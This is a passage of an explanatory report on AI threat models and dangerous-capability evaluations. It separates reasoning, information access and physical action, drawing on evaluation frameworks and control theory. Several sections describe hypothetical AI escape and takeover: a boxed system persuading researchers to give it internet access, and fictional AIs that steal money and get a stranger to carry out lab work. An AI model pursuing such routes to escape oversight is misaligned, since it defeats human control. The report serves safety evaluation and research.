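# Reasoning Skill, Information Access and Physical Action in Threat Models of Dangerous AI Capabilities

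## Reasoning, information and action as separate parts of a threat

In AI safety, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause a particular harm, or help someone else cause it. Developers and governments use threat models to decide what to test before a release and how much protection a system needs. Someone or something has to work out what to do, have the relevant facts, and be able to act on the world, whether the harm involves a biology laboratory or a computer network. These requirements are separate, and a test may provide evidence about only one of them.

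Repairing an unfamiliar washing machine can take reasoning, information and physical action, and the repair can fail for lack of any one of them. An owner with the service manual and a full toolbox may still be unable to work out the fault from the symptoms (the drum fills and hums but does not turn). An owner who reasons better but has no manual may fail because the machine shows a fault code that only the manual explains. A third owner may know which part has failed but lack the unusual screwdriver needed to open the casing. Training in fault-finding could help the first owner, but it would not help the third, who needs the screwdriver.

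*Reasoning skill* is how well a system draws conclusions and makes plans from the information it has. *Information access* is which facts the system can draw on. *Actuation*, a term from engineering, is whatever lets a system change the world: software permissions, machines, money, or people who follow its advice.

An AI system can get facts from three sources. A language model retains many facts from its training text, and it can look up others if someone connects it to a search engine or a document store. It can also observe something new, such as the output of a program it has just run or a reading from an instrument, and only observation can supply facts that nobody has written down yet. For the repairer, these sources correspond to a past apprenticeship, the manual, and a meter held across the motor terminals. Anyone who wants to restrict the information has to block each source separately,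 by filtering the training text, cutting off the search tool or withholding the instrument.

Memory counts as information here, even though remembered facts sit in the same trained weights as everything else a model can do, and a fluent answer from memory looks just like a reasoned one. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a good reason for this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. Their character Kevin sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has seen all of these vases before, with their labels, and remembers them. His success is evidence that he recognises the vases, but not that he can detect a forgery. They cite a real case in which Kıcıman and colleagues, while testing GPT-4's causal reasoning, found that the model had largely memorised one of the test sets.

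In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) define retrieval as identifying or recalling relevant information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving something from that information by inference, calculation, comparison or tracking a changing state. Most tasks need both, so they treat the two as ends of a continuum. They also point out that a single accuracy figure does not show whether a model memorised its answers or reasoned its way to them. The balance between the two also varies by field. In four of the five medical benchmarks that *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) examined, accuracy correlated more closely with the quality of a model's knowledge than with the quality of its reasoning.

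Memorised answers can still be dangerous. Harding and Sharadin allow that if Kevin only ever meets vases he has memorised, he does have the ability in that setting. Similarly, in a threat, a remembered procedure works as well as a derived one as long as the situation matches the remembered one. Having a fact in memory can also help a model more than having the same fact in a document. *SynthWorlds* (2025) compared models on matched real and invented worlds, and giving them the relevant documents reduced the advantage of remembered facts but did not eliminate it.

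### From threat model to threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would matter in a threat model. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and work with specialists to describe how an attack might unfold. They use these scenarios to decide what to test. They then compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger protections. A mistake in the scenario affects every later step, so even a very precise test may measure something that no attacker lacked.

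Carter Musheno considers the same problem from the attacker's side in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Musheno counts a skill as a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. In Musheno's comparison, the actor's expertise, money, materials, staff and access are rungs on a ladder. AI adds some rungs, and how much closer that brings the actor to the goal depends on which rungs were already there and which are still missing. An actor who learns about uranium enrichment from a model, for example, still needs centrifuges.

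The assessments that need the fewest resources use question sets and other standard benchmarks. In a *relative capability assessment*, a developer compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that it has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer infers that it adds no risk. The Frontier Model Forum's examples of benchmarks for this comparison include LAB-Bench, which covers practical biology research, and WMDP, which covers knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The Forum concedes that such tests often connect only indirectly to real harm and do not account for constraints such as restricted access to hazardous materials and specialised facilities. A question set also does not test the ability to act, and it gives a single score for memory and reasoning together.

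A *bottleneck assessment* tests whether a model can help an attacker overcome a particular obstacle that specialists believe prevents serious harm. If they think novices fail because they lack laboratory skill, the test measures whether a model could guide novices through laboratory protocols. One existing test compares a model's answers to virology troubleshooting problems with those of medical professionals. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level, developers can treat that as evidence that the obstacle remains. However, the specialists may have picked the wrong obstacle. The Forum adds that a model performs differently on the same test when it has internet access and tools, and that attackers could combine two models with complementary strengths.

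*Threat simulation assessments* play out a substantial part of the scenario from beginning to end. Evaluators might give biology novices a sequence of safe stand-in tasks, some with the model and some with only ordinary online resources, or leave a model alone in a test environment to find and exploit software weaknesses. These assessments come closest to the real threat, but they take so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model. The organisers of a rigorous trial give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to supply themselves. Success therefore shows what novices can do when someone else has already handled much of the physical action.

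*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the common design for measuring it, in which one group has AI tools and the other has basic internet access but no AI assistance. Because the control group can search the internet, the study measures what the model adds to looking things up online. But control participants may still get AI help from search engines, which now include AI, or from a commercial chatbot they use after hours. Either would shrink the measured difference.

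Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) uses it for gains by bad actors on harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and when it does, it means improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants.

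*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. Evaluators try different prompts, train the model further on the task, use versions that refuse less, or add *scaffolding*, software that organises the model's work over many steps and passes its commands to other programs. A poor result after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger computing budgets and repeated attempts but left out more elaborate search strategies, so it presents its results as a conservative lower bound.

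### Capability, propensity and affordance

AI safety researchers more often distinguish between capability, propensity and affordances. *Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions when directed to. *Propensity* is what it tends to do when it has a choice. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for affecting the world that the system's surroundings provide, such as internet access. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for capability tests to assess hazards and propensity tests to assess how likely the capabilities are to cause harm. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities, propensities and affordances as sources of risk.

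*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, classifies a system's capabilities by the affordances they depend on. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after gaining more affordances from its current situation. If a model knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection, browsing is only an absolute capability. If a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can open a web page with a calculator, six-digit addition is a reachable capability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends checking whether the task needs each affordance and using permissions to narrow the ones that remain.

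In this scheme, reasoning skill belongs with absolute capability, actuation mostly with affordances, and information access partly with each. None of the three covers propensity, because they concern what a system could bring about, not whether it would. Facts the model remembers are part of capability. So are facts in an attached database, because Sharkey and colleagues define an AI system as the model together with its prompts and retrieval databases. They observe that adding documentation for cyberattack software to a prompt or database could give the system a new offensive capability. Yet they class a live internet connection, which could supply the same documentation, as an affordance. Access to the same facts can therefore count as capability in one system and as an affordance in another, depending on how an engineer connected them.

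Other papers make similar distinctions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and argues that removing any one of these would deal with most loss-of-control risk. This supports measuring them separately, since a defender can then choose which to remove. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also list access separately from capability, but they warn against multiplying such factors into one universal equation, because how much each matters depends on the pathway. The warning also applies to reasoning, information and physical action, because one can sometimes make up for a shortage of another. For example, a patient repairer without a manual may be able to work out the missing information from the wiring.

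### What a capability claim has to state

In practice, "capability" often covers all three components. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, which includes both knowledge and action. OpenAI's safety policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, includes under capability elicitation "connecting the model to whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance". This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but evaluators cannot tell from the resulting score alone whether a high result came from better reasoning, a search tool that found the answer, or a program that did the work.

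Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, explain what has gone wrong in such cases. They treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions, the kind of property that fragility is. A wine glass is fragile while it sits untouched on a shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough, and one measures its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. A disposition is therefore a relationship, which they write as

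$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta),$$

the probability of a behaviour $v$ given the relevant features of the situation, $\pi$, and the system's own properties, $\theta$. For a capability, the features that matter are demands, such as the number of steps in a calculation or the specialised knowledge a cyberattack calls for. For a propensity they are incentives: whether the user offers a moral justification, say, or whether there are signs of monitoring. The authors name tool availability and time as further features that may need varying.

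A benchmark average discards this structure. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of tea with eight indicators, including unlabelled tubes of liquid, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. Five of the eight react, so the tea's temperature is reported as 62.5%. The figure rises with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators happen to be available.

On this account, the claim "The model can do X" is incomplete unless it specifies the test conditions and the system tested, since a bare model, the same model behind safety filters, and the same model with a search tool have different dispositions. The account's comparison is with a glass in a protective box, which is easy to confuse with a strong glass. Whether evaluators count the search tool as part of the system or as a test condition matters less than whether they tell the reader. *Steerability of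 Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what a system can do "under a stated evaluation protocol". *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without an account of the elicitation, a capability claim is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what the account should include, such as how evaluators accessed the model, the settings they chose, its auxiliary tools and its computing budget.

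A formula from *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, shows how far the conditions can move the answer. It defines the capability of a model on a task $X$ as

$$\mathrm{Cap}(X; a) = P\big(X = 1 \mid do(A_{Pa(X)} = a)\big),$$

the chance of success when the experimenter sets the task's prerequisites to the state $a$. With nothing supplied, this gives the model's *natural* capability. Correct prerequisites give its *intrinsic* capability, and deliberately false ones its *resilience*. The owner of the washing machine would likewise have one success rate unaided, another with the right diagnosis in hand, and a third after a confident neighbour has blamed the wrong part. All of them are true of the same person.

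Conditions matter even more for threats than for ordinary testing. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do something if there is at least one set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task (loosely, when it "tries"). That seems right for skill in general, since Kevin does not lose his skill at judging vases when the light is bad. But someone estimating a risk also needs to know what the conditions are and whether an attacker could arrange them.

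The dispositional account asks for more than evaluators can currently deliver. Voudouris and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows which features of a cybersecurity task shape a language model's performance on it, and that evaluators cannot run the most dangerous tasks at all. They propose varying the demands of harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating to the dangerous ones, which works only if the two kinds of task share the structure that matters for performance. Evaluators can much more easily write down the conditions of a test, which requires no theory.

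### Hard cases

*Tacit knowledge* is practical know-how that is hard to put in writing and that people usually learn by doing. For example, an experienced repairer can feel when a bolt is about to strip its thread. Some of this know-how is information that nobody has recorded, and a good adviser can pass it on, for instance by telling someone to stop at the first resistance or listen for the click. The rest is manual skill, which a person who lacks it must get by practice, by hiring someone, or from a machine. By convention, whatever words, pictures or video can convey counts as information access, and manual skill counts as actuation. Finding where the split falls in a given task requires experiments. Musheno's CSIS piece lists tacit technique, along with materials and repeated validation, among the things still missing after AI has helped someone write a laboratory protocol.

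Tool use calls for a different division, because a system can have a tool without being good at using it. Sharkey and colleagues note that developers often have to supply prompts or extra training before a model can work an interface it has been given. Skill with a tool, along with any instructions the system draws on, counts as reasoning skill, while having the tool and being permitted to use it count as access. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, draws a related distinction by classing an agent's components and design as affordances and executing code as a capability. The kind of access depends on what the tool does at the step in question. A web browser gives information access when it reads a page and actuation when it places an order. A calculator does some of the reasoning itself, so a score earned with one measures the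 model and calculator together.

Persuasion is reasoning that acts through other people. Working out what would convince someone is reasoning, and knowing that person's circumstances is information. The actuation is the channel that carries the message and the person who then sends the money or opens the door. Sharkey and colleagues list monitors "and the people looking at them" among the physical interfaces of an AI system. The distinction between a text and its effect matters for propaganda. Musheno observes that AI can generate propaganda at scale without having the trusted audience that would give it influence. Advice also acts through people, since a novice whom a model talks through a procedure supplies the actuation.

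The boundary is also least stable for persuasion. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a highly capable system whose only link to the outside is a terminal for talking to its researchers. It can do very little at that moment, but it might persuade them to give it internet access.

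## How information and means of action limit what reasoning can achieve

Suppose someone wants to open a lock with a three-digit code. There are 1,000 possible codes, the lock jams permanently after 10 tries, and there is no clue to which code the owner chose. The best anyone can do, however well they reason, is try 10 different codes, which works 1% of the time.

Now suppose the owner has left a note that reads "First digit: how many primes are there below 20?" Anyone who can solve the puzzle knows that the code starts with 8. That leaves 100 codes, so 10 tries succeed 10% of the time. Anyone who cannot solve it still has a 1% chance, but anyone who trusts a wrong answer has no chance, because all 10 tries will start with the wrong digit.

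Let $n$ be the number of tries the lock allows, up to 100, and let $q$ be the chance that the person solves the puzzle (assuming they know when they have failed). The chance of opening the lock is then

$$P = \frac{n}{1000}\,(1 + 9q).$$

The effects of skill, information and action multiply here. Without the note, there is no puzzle to solve, so $q$ is 0 for everyone. Without access to the dial, $n$ is 0, and $P$ is 0 even for someone who knows the whole code. Ten extra tries add one percentage point for a person who cannot solve the puzzle and ten points for a person who can. There is no sensible way to split the gain from 1% to 10% between skill and the note, since neither adds anything without the other. But one factor can sometimes replace another. A person with no note also reaches 10% with 100 tries.

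Acting can produce information too. Suppose there is no note, but a light comes on whenever the first digit of a try is right. A simple strategy is to change the first digit with every try until the light comes on, then keep that digit and vary the other two. If the light comes on at the first try, all 10 tries have the right first digit. If it comes on at the second try, nine do, and so on down to one. The strategy therefore opens the lock for 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 of the 1,000 codes, a success rate of 5.5%.

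With a separate light for each digit, the success rate rises to 100%. The person tries 000, 111 and so on up to 888, and any digit whose light has not come on by then must be a 9. The dial and the number of tries stay the same, but someone who ignored the lights would still succeed only 1% of the time.

### The general model

The same structure applies to any agent, human or artificial. Let $x$ be the true state of the world, which the agent does not know. The agent receives an observation $y$, whose probability $\sigma(y \mid x)$ depends on that state, and then picks an action from the set $A$ of actions open to it. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for turning observations into actions. An agent with limited skill and computing power, $k$, can find and carry out only some of the possible policies, the set $\Pi_k$. If $u$ measures how good the outcome is for the agent, the best average result it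 can reach is

$$V(k, \sigma, A) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_k} \mathbb{E}\big[u(x, \pi(y))\big], \qquad \pi(y) \in A.$$

More skill or more actions can never lower this maximum, because the agent can still do whatever it could do before. But if $A$ contains a single action, no amount of skill or information changes the result. If the observation is unrelated to the state, the agent can still work out the best fixed plan, but further reasoning gains nothing after that. Over several steps, the agent's actions also affect what it observes next, as with the lights on the lock.

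Engineers divide a controller's work in much the same way. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* describes three steps. Sensors gather data about the system (estimation), the controller processes the data according to a plan (decision), and it then acts on the system (actuation). In this report's terms, these are newly observed information, reasoning skill and actuation. A controller can skip estimation, as with a hand brake, which works the same way whatever the car is doing.

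### When one source of information beats another

Two sources of information often differ in kind as well as amount, so the one that provides more is not always better. In 1951 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source is better than another for every purpose. He called a source an experiment, meaning anything that produces signals whose probabilities depend on the state of the world. One experiment is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its signals from the other's by adding noise or dropping detail, without looking at the world again. A note that records only whether the lock's first digit is odd or even is a garbling of a note that gives the digit. The odd-or-even note leaves 500 possible codes and a 2% chance of success.

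*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three conditions that Blackwell proved equivalent for experiments $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$:

- $\sigma'$ is a garbling of $\sigma$.
- Every decision strategy that someone can carry out with $\sigma'$ is also achievable with $\sigma$.
- Every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever they stand to lose, does at least as well with $\sigma$ as with $\sigma'$.

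The first condition implies the third because a person with the better source can garble it and then copy whatever the other person does. The converse is harder to prove. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) does so by showing that if $\sigma'$ is not a garbling of $\sigma$, then $\sigma'$ earns strictly more in some decision problem. This holds because the results achievable with $\sigma$ form a convex set, and a plane can always separate such a set from a point outside it. The plane's slope gives the payoffs of that decision problem.

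*Weighted Garbling* (2024) points out that Blackwell's ordering is demanding and leaves many experiments unranked. A clue to the lock's last two digits contains twice as many bits as a clue to the first digit, but it is useless to someone whose prize depends only on the first digit. A single score for how much a model knows therefore cannot show how useful its knowledge would be to an attacker, because that depends on which facts the attacker lacks.

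The theorem does not account for skill. It covers decision-makers who can use any rule for turning signals into actions, while real agents can use only the rules in $\Pi_k$. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) notes that two sources rank equally if one merely relabels the other's signals. The puzzle on the note is such a relabelling, with a question standing for each digit, so it ranks equally with the bare digit in Blackwell's ordering, even though it is less useful to someone who cannot solve it. If the note were instead in a cipher with a secret key, an agent without the key would lack information, and even an excellent reasoner might be unable to read the note.

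The theorem also limits reasoning, because thinking about a signal is a way of processing it, and processing cannot add information about the state of the world that the signal lacks. A better reasoner can learn more from the note but, however skilled, cannot work out the second digit from it.

### How much control a bit of information can buy

Blackwell's theorem ranks sources without saying how much any of them is worth. For a controller trying to bring a system into a particular state, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, found an upper limit. They measure uncertainty about the system as entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and the lock's code has about ten. Control means reducing the entropy, so that a system which could have been in many states ends up in few. An *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the system's current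 state, and a *closed-loop* controller looks first. Their bound is

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X; C).$$

The left side is the entropy that a closed-loop controller can remove. The right side is the sum of the most entropy an open-loop controller could remove and the *mutual information* $I(X;C)$, the number of bits the controller has learned about the system. Each bit learned therefore allows at most one extra bit of control. The inequality has no term for decision skill, so the bound applies to any controller, regardless of its skill.

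One example is a switch that is equally likely to be in position 0 or 1, which a controller can either flip or leave alone. If the controller acts without looking, the switch is still equally likely to be in either position afterwards, so open-loop control removes no uncertainty about its position. If the controller looks first, it learns one bit of information, which lets it remove one bit of uncertainty by flipping the switch only when it is at 1, so the switch always ends at 0.

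The controller would not need to look at the switch if it had better means of action. For example, adding a reset button that forced the switch to 0 from either position would let open-loop control remove the whole bit of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd observe that their controller needs information only because its actions just rearrange the states. Similarly, an attacker with a crude but powerful tool may need to know very little about the target, and restricting information does little to defend against such a tool.

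In their longer paper, Touchette and Lloyd define *control loss* as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when both the starting state and the controller's action are known. Noise in the actuator causes this loss, and more observation beforehand can't remove it.

The bound has two limits. First, reducing entropy is necessary for control but not sufficient, since a controller that reliably forced the switch into the wrong position would reduce entropy as much as possible. Second, the bound covers only a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) calls the version for many steps very weak, because it guarantees the inequality for some strategy but not for every strategy. It also leaves out what earlier measurements contribute to later actions. Adding up the bits in a long plan and applying the bound therefore cannot show that the plan is impossible.

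### Deducing physics from a falling apple

Neither theorem quantifies how much a very good reasoner could learn from the observations it has. The best-known argument that it could learn an enormous amount is *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI. In the story's world, where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker at one bit per second. After about a month and a half they have sent 4,194,304 bits, which turn out to be a kind of picture, and then they stop for ten years. People spend the decade working out what sort of space the picture shows. The second picture lets them guess how objects move there, the third forces a major correction, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling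 apple, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis but as one "under direct consideration".

His first premise is that the laws of physics are simple and that mathematicians can invent the necessary tools without the data. Riemann, for example, worked out his geometries before Einstein used them. Defenders of the claim add that general relativity might take less than a kilobyte to write down, whereas a few images contain megabytes. But a theory that predicts the pixels must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and that description is much longer than the physics.

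The second premise is that human science falls far short of the theoretical limit. Yudkowsky states this limit as the rule that each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty ideal bits would single out one hypothesis in a million. He adds that a repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it doesn't correlate with. In a 2023 reply, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal argued largely from the difference between raw and useful data. For example, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on is no better than a toy camera, and frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

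The argument also needs the frames to favour the right theory over its rivals, and titotal's objections to this are strong. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no sign of it, because the force between them is a few trillionths of a newton and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A viewer who sees only the apples could explain their fall just as well by a constant push from the ground, or by supposing that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. titotal's pictures of an apple and grass were computer graphics, and the code that produced them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

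In terms of probability, seeing the frames $D$ changes the odds between two theories according to

$$\frac{P(T_1 \mid D)}{P(T_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_1)}{P(D \mid T_2)} \cdot \frac{P(T_1)}{P(T_2)}.$$

If both theories predict the same frames, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds do not change. More thinking can improve the starting odds, for instance by showing that one theory is simpler, but it cannot change that factor.

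Part of the dispute is over what Yudkowsky claimed. titotal takes him to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, but Yudkowsky wrote only that it would be a hypothesis under consideration. He may well be right about that weaker claim. The spaceship example even supports it, because Einstein's route to general relativity began with the thought that someone in a closed, accelerating cabin could not tell acceleration from gravity. But for the same reason, the frames cannot show whether the theory is true. To find that out, astronomers had to watch Mercury's orbit and photograph starlight passing close to the Sun. Thinking of a theory depends mostly on reasoning skill, but testing it requires the right observations.

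*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. A system that passed with the data Einstein had would be very impressive, but it would have had centuries of astronomy to draw on, which is far more information than three video frames of an apple.

Yudkowsky's last premise is about speed and action. The humans in the story think so much faster than the aliens that half a billion human years pass in three alien days. Yet for about the first million of those years they can only watch and plan, and they begin to act only after the aliens teach them how to signal back. They then talk their way to internet access, read the aliens' physics papers, steal money and pay an unsuspecting stranger to mix some vials. By the end they have far more information than the flickering stars gave them, and a way to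 act physically through someone else. The story is therefore better evidence for the danger of a system that uses its skill to gain new access than for what a system could deduce from a webcam.

### Chaos, and agents that can keep correcting

Even a reasoner that knows the laws governing a system perfectly cannot always predict what the system will do. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially, so two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different outcomes. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that this limits how good any intelligence can become at some skills. For example, after about 10 days, historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do.

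Their research group, AI Impacts, worked through a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius $R$, at least a distance $L$ apart. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny sideways distance $db$. It then hits the curved disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. If $\theta$ is the angle at which the ball strikes, then $b = R\sin\theta$, so the angle is off by $d\theta = db/(R\cos\theta)$. A reflection doubles this, and by the time the ball reaches the next disk the error has grown to at least

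$$2L\,d\theta = \frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,db \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,db.$$

With disks of radius 2 centimetres set 5 centimetres apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5. An error the width of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can no longer predict whether the ball will hit the next disk.

AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the finest precision possible, which is probably too strict. For something as heavy as a pinball, the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics would by itself allow a much more precise starting position, enough for a little over 20 bounces. This helps the player little, because the extra bounces require a starting position about ten million times more precise. Heninger and Johnson describe this pattern as better measurement bringing only logarithmic returns.

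AI Impacts explains that good pinball players still succeed by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming for ramps that bring it back, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the board. Critics of the argument from chaos use such cases to argue that an agent with a goal does not have to predict everything in advance if it can keep observing and correcting, and that it can often choose a plan that does not depend on the unpredictable part. They add that the argument would also apply to people, who cannot predict chaotic systems either but still sail ships through bad weather.

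Touchette and Lloyd's bound gives the minimum information needed for this correction. If every action available to a controller lets errors grow by a factor of $2^{\lambda}$ per step, the controller must learn at least $\lambda$ bits per step just to stop its uncertainty from growing. For the pinball this is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits per bounce, which any cheap camera could supply. The agent would also need a way to nudge the ball after each bounce. Engineers already do something similar with turbulent air or water. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a theory of this kind to reducing drag in a turbulent flow, using sensors and actuators at the wall.

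Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that has to run unattended, but a much smaller one to an agent with continuous access. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses chaos to dismiss stories in which a confined AI says one odd sentence that sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe. It also notes that people can partly control the weather, by seeding clouds for example, but only if they adjust what they do every day. It argues that chaos in the brain makes people harder to manipulate, since no simulation of a particular person's neurons would stay accurate for more than about a second. That may rule out scripting a whole conversation in advance, but confidence tricksters manage without such a script by adjusting to the victim's reactions. AI Impacts acknowledges that it had not checked how far people can already brainwash one another, and it does not conclude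 that a superintelligence would generally have little advantage over people.

It therefore matters for a threat model whether the attacker can see the results of each step and respond to them. Cutting off that feedback can restore a limit on what the attacker can achieve, even if its skill is unchanged.

### Whether AI progress needs new data from the world

The same disagreement has returned over how fast AI itself can improve. Many forecasts include an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors, repeatedly speeding up progress. If this could happen inside a data centre, a system might become dangerous in every field before it had much contact with any of them.

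Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise on. The internet holds a vast record of programming work, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed therefore thinks an algorithm that learns more from each example would not help with these jobs, because there are no examples to learn from.

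On this view, simulation would not fill the gap either, because the AI researchers in the data centre could not tell whether their simulations were right. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On one well-known programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information, such as what customers will pay for a product, does not exist until someone offers it for sale.

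Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that today's models need too much data but still expects an intelligence explosion. Its main argument distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the algorithm that learned chess can also learn Go. Forethought expects AIs doing research in a data centre to find an algorithm that learns a new job from no more experience than a person needs. Gathering that experience would then be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would record about 300 years of experience per job.

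Forethought does expect delays. Data shortages might significantly hold up the automation of AI research. After that, models would have to master new techniques that no human had written about and produce better training data than any human could. Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. It guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, although some companies may refuse to share their data.

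Both sides accept that someone has to collect facts about real jobs, but they disagree about how many and how fast. Reed is right that better algorithms cannot help where no data exists, but this does not rule out a short, intense period of collection. Forethought's distinction between networks and algorithms is also sound. For AI research itself, the real setting is the data centre, where the system can act and see the results.

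The four-month estimate seems weaker. It assumes that thousands of employers and workers agree to be filmed, which is a matter of access, not intelligence. Recordings also don't show what would have happened if people had acted differently. To surpass people at negotiating or running a factory, a system would probably have to try things and wait for the results, and some results take months however fast the system reasons. Neither essay reports an experiment that would settle the question.

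### Proofs and proteins

How much information and means of action limit reasoning depends a great deal on the field, and mathematics and protein design differ widely. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate, was one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with its model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the day after the announcement.

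Nobody had to measure anything new, because the axioms of mathematics already determined whether the hypothesis was true. People lacked the reasoning to get from the axioms to the answer. Claude and Alpöge did use a great deal of existing information, including more than a century of other people's mathematics. But a failed attempt uses only computing time, and the only action required is to write the proof down. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that the software, called Lean, checks whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results, which doesn't require a laboratory. In the model's terms, $\sigma$ and $A$ no longer limited progress, which depended on $k$.

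Specialised biology models can help supply protein sequences and choose candidates, but a design is only a prediction until someone makes the molecule and tests in a laboratory whether it binds to its target.

Better models may raise the share of designs that work, and asking models to predict the results of unpublished experiments is one way to test how much reasoning can establish before laboratory work. For now, predictions help designers choose what to test, but they can test only a limited number of designs. If each design had an independent 10% chance of binding, someone who could test one would usually fail, while someone who could test ten would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. Someone with no laboratory could produce ten designs but couldn't find out whether any of them worked.

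## Tests that fix or vary what a model is told

There are several ways to separate what a model knows from how well it reasons. Evaluators can ask it to predict the results of unpublished experiments, stop it from looking anything up, vary how much of the same paper it sees, remove facts from its training text, or give it raw data to interpret. None of these tests isolates reasoning completely, because a model always brings some remembered facts to the task.

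### Closed-book questions

In a *closed-book* test, the model gets a question and has nothing to consult. The Virology Capabilities Test is a set of difficult closed-book questions about practical virology, some with images. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group that tests models for developers, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% with the company's biological filters switched off. The baseline for human experts is 21.6%.

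As with other question sets, this score combines memory and reasoning. Suppose the model remembers the answers to a share $r$ of the questions and can work out a share $s$ of the rest. Its score is then

$$S = r + (1 - r)\,s.$$

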